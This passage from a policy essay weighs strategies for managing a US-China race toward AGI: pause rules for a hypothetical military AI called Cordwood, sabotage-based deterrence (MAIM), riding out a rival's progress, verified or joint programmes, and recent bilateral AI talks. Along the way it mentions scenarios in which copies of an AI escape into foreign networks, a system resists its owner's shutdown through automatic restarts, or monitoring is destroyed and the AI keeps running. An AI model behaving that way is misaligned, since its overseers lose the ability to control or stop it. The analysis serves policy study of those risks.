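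The rule should then say exactly what stops. For example, the ministry could halt training and attacks on foreign networks but keep an older version of Cordwood running to block intruders. The rule should also set conditions for restarting, such as the repaired system passing a new test from a different team. Without such conditions, the pause might end as soon as people stopped worrying.

The most important rule may be whether work continues or stops when nobody makes a decision. If work continues until the minister wins a vote to stop it, the director can keep it going by delaying the meeting. Delay would instead keep work stopped if the director had to win a vote before it could continue. Any power to waive this requirement would weaken it, so the minister might require a signed explanation and immediate notice to the legislature for each waiver.

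A sensitive trigger will cause false alarms. If the ministry runs one test a week and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 41 percent chance of at least one unnecessary halt in a year. Officials would soon be tempted to ignore the rule. Requiring two independent tests to fail in the same week would reduce that chance to about 0.5 percent. But if each test catches 90 percent of real faults, only 81 percent would trigger both. The ministry could halt work for a day after one alarm, and for months only if a second test confirmed the fault.

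No stopping rule can remove the fear that a rival will continue. The minister may accept a short pause for repairs, but she will find a long one much easier to defend if the rival has to stop as well.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that fear of sabotage could deter states from trying to gain control of the world through AI. If one state tried, others would disable its project. They might secretly corrupt a training run and, if that failed, physically attack the data centre. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and argues that the threat already exists, because sabotaging a large AI project is relatively easy.

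The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas nuclear deterrence depended on neither side being able to win by doing so. This difference is one of Mazarr's main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

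Sabotage can deter a project only if rivals can see it advancing. They could watch a data centre's power use or recruit a spy among its staff, but these methods do not reveal exactly what a model can do. Suppose a state watches 20 large foreign projects, one of which is dangerous. Its analysts detect a dangerous project 90 percent of the time and wrongly raise an alarm over a harmless one 10 percent of the time. On average, they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so if the state attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

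The attacker must also be able to reach the project. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised MAIM partly on this ground. In Mazarr's summary, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This argument is persuasive if the aim is to destroy an entire AI industry, but weaker if a state only wants to delay one project, since a single well-placed cyberattack might do that.

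Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known example of such an attack. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have used it to damage about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. It got into a plant that was not connected to the internet, and Iran did not start a war over it. But Iran replaced the machines, and the worm spread to many computers elsewhere. An AI developer might recover faster than Iran, because it can save copies of a model during training and restart from the last good one.

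Deterrence also needs a clear threshold, so that a government knows what will provoke an attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" at different speeds in different fields, which would leave no obvious moment to strike. In a later essay answering critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja proposed deterring projects that automate AI research, rather than waiting for a certain level of intelligence, and argued that deterrence can work with imperfect information. Their threshold is more useful because it describes an activity. But AI companies already use AI in their research, so governments would still have to agree on how much human direction is enough.

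Finally, both sides would have to keep a limited attack from becoming a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Participants in the RAND exercise regarded a Chinese cyberattack as an act of war, so even an attack of that kind could escalate. But the attack in that scenario had killed 26 people, and officials might respond less forcefully to a ruined training run.

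Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state that believed it was close to superintelligence might rush to build it before being attacked, then use it to prevent an attack. They think constant suspicion could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

For people worried about losing control of AI, MAIM has the advantage that it could stop a reckless foreign project without its government's consent. But the fear of sabotage would encourage protections, such as automatic restarts, that make a system harder for its owner to shut down. A clumsy attack could also destroy a project's monitoring equipment and leave the AI running.

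### Riding out a rival's progress

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND in April 2026, proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. If a rival cannot gain a decisive advantage by reaching AGI first, the United States has less reason to race it or to attack its data centres.

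Mazarr's own proposal is similar, but adds better intelligence, enough investment to stay level, and a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development. Jackson gives another reason not to fear coming second. A country that handles AI accidents well could eventually benefit more from AI than a rival that came first but suffered repeated disruption. He illustrates this with hypothetical scenarios, so it is a possibility rather than a forecast.

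The rideout strategy needs no agreed threshold, and a mistaken guess about a rival's progress would be less likely to start a war. It also works better if AGI arrives gradually, because people would have time to strengthen their defences. But it does not stop anyone from building AGI, so if a rival lost control of a very powerful system, Americans would have to rely on those defences against an AI that might find ways around them. Some of the protections also conflict. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry to protect them from attack, but officials in an emergency like RAND's would want to know where everything was.

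### Joint and verified programmes

Governments could instead stop one another by agreement. In a verified programme, each country would keep its own laboratories but let others check that it was obeying shared limits. In a joint programme, the countries would build AGI together in one place, and each government's staff could see the results and object.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to explore when states might cooperate. In its model, growing shared dangers from misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI could give rivals a reason to limit AI. This depends on both governments believing that the dangers are shared, and Chinese officials appeared unconvinced of that at talks in 2024.

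In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might check large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check the record against the snapshots. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a hidden data centre. This might reveal an oversized training run without exposing all of its secrets. It would be less useful against a small team modifying a finished model, and it would not resolve Vaynman and Volpe's concern that military and civilian AI are too closely connected to inspect separately.

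A joint programme would make secret progress harder and reduce each side's fear of the other. Its members would still have to decide who could use the finished system and who could switch it off. The United States faced a similar problem in 1946, when it proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. It offered to give up its bombs once controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and objected to losing its veto over punishments for violations. The plan failed, and both countries built large arsenals.

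| | Threat of sabotage | Rideout | Verified agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop a rival's project? | Perhaps for a time | No | Yes, while the rival complies |
| Knowledge of the rival's progress | Essential, mostly from spying | Useful for preparing defences | Essential, with help from inspectors |
| A clear threshold | Needed to avoid surprise attacks | Not needed | Needed in the text |
| Most serious failure | A war that starts from a mistake | An escaped AI that defeats the defences | A secret project |

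Of these approaches, only a verified agreement could give the minister a long pause without her unilaterally giving up her lead, but it is also the hardest to obtain. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

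### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have made more modest progress. At their first formal AI talks, in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and wanted to discuss export controls, according to four participants cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding has no provision for inspections. It also covers only the final decision, so it would not necessarily prevent an AI from analysing the warnings a president relies on.

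Interest in talks revived in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed American and Chinese officials with its ability to break into computer systems. In September, as part of trade negotiations, the two sides held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a further exchange. The White House said the exchange would take place "by November", while China said "in November", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

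The channel could have helped in the RAND exercise, where all four groups wanted China's cooperation and said that establishing a back channel beforehand would be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. If copies of Cordwood escaped into Chinese networks, the ministry could use such a channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But a government that had ordered one would say the same. The explanation would be more convincing if the ministry also supplied the technical details Chinese engineers needed to find and block the copies, although this would expose some of its secrets.

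The governments have not published the rules for the channel. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said each country would first need its own system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree which incidents to report to each other. It is also unclear who would answer a call. Economic officials led the September dialogue and may know little about a secret military system.

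Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement he described is much broader than the 2024 understanding, but the evidence for it is weaker because it did not appear in any written statement from the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Chinese state media reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

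Neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how it would check compliance with their agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). They have not said whether a commander must approve each attack or could approve a whole operation once, a question that Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises. If one approval is enough, the agreement would allow most of the delegation that could lead to a gradual loss of control.

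The formal exchange due in November was a separate meeting. Both sides confirmed it for the 27th, according to Taiwan's United Daily News, and on 24 November the Chinese business publication Caixin still described it as due that month. Whether it took place is unconfirmed. The agenda was probably practical. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, listed the definition of a serious loss of control, the deadline for reporting one, and the consequences for a government that fails to report it.
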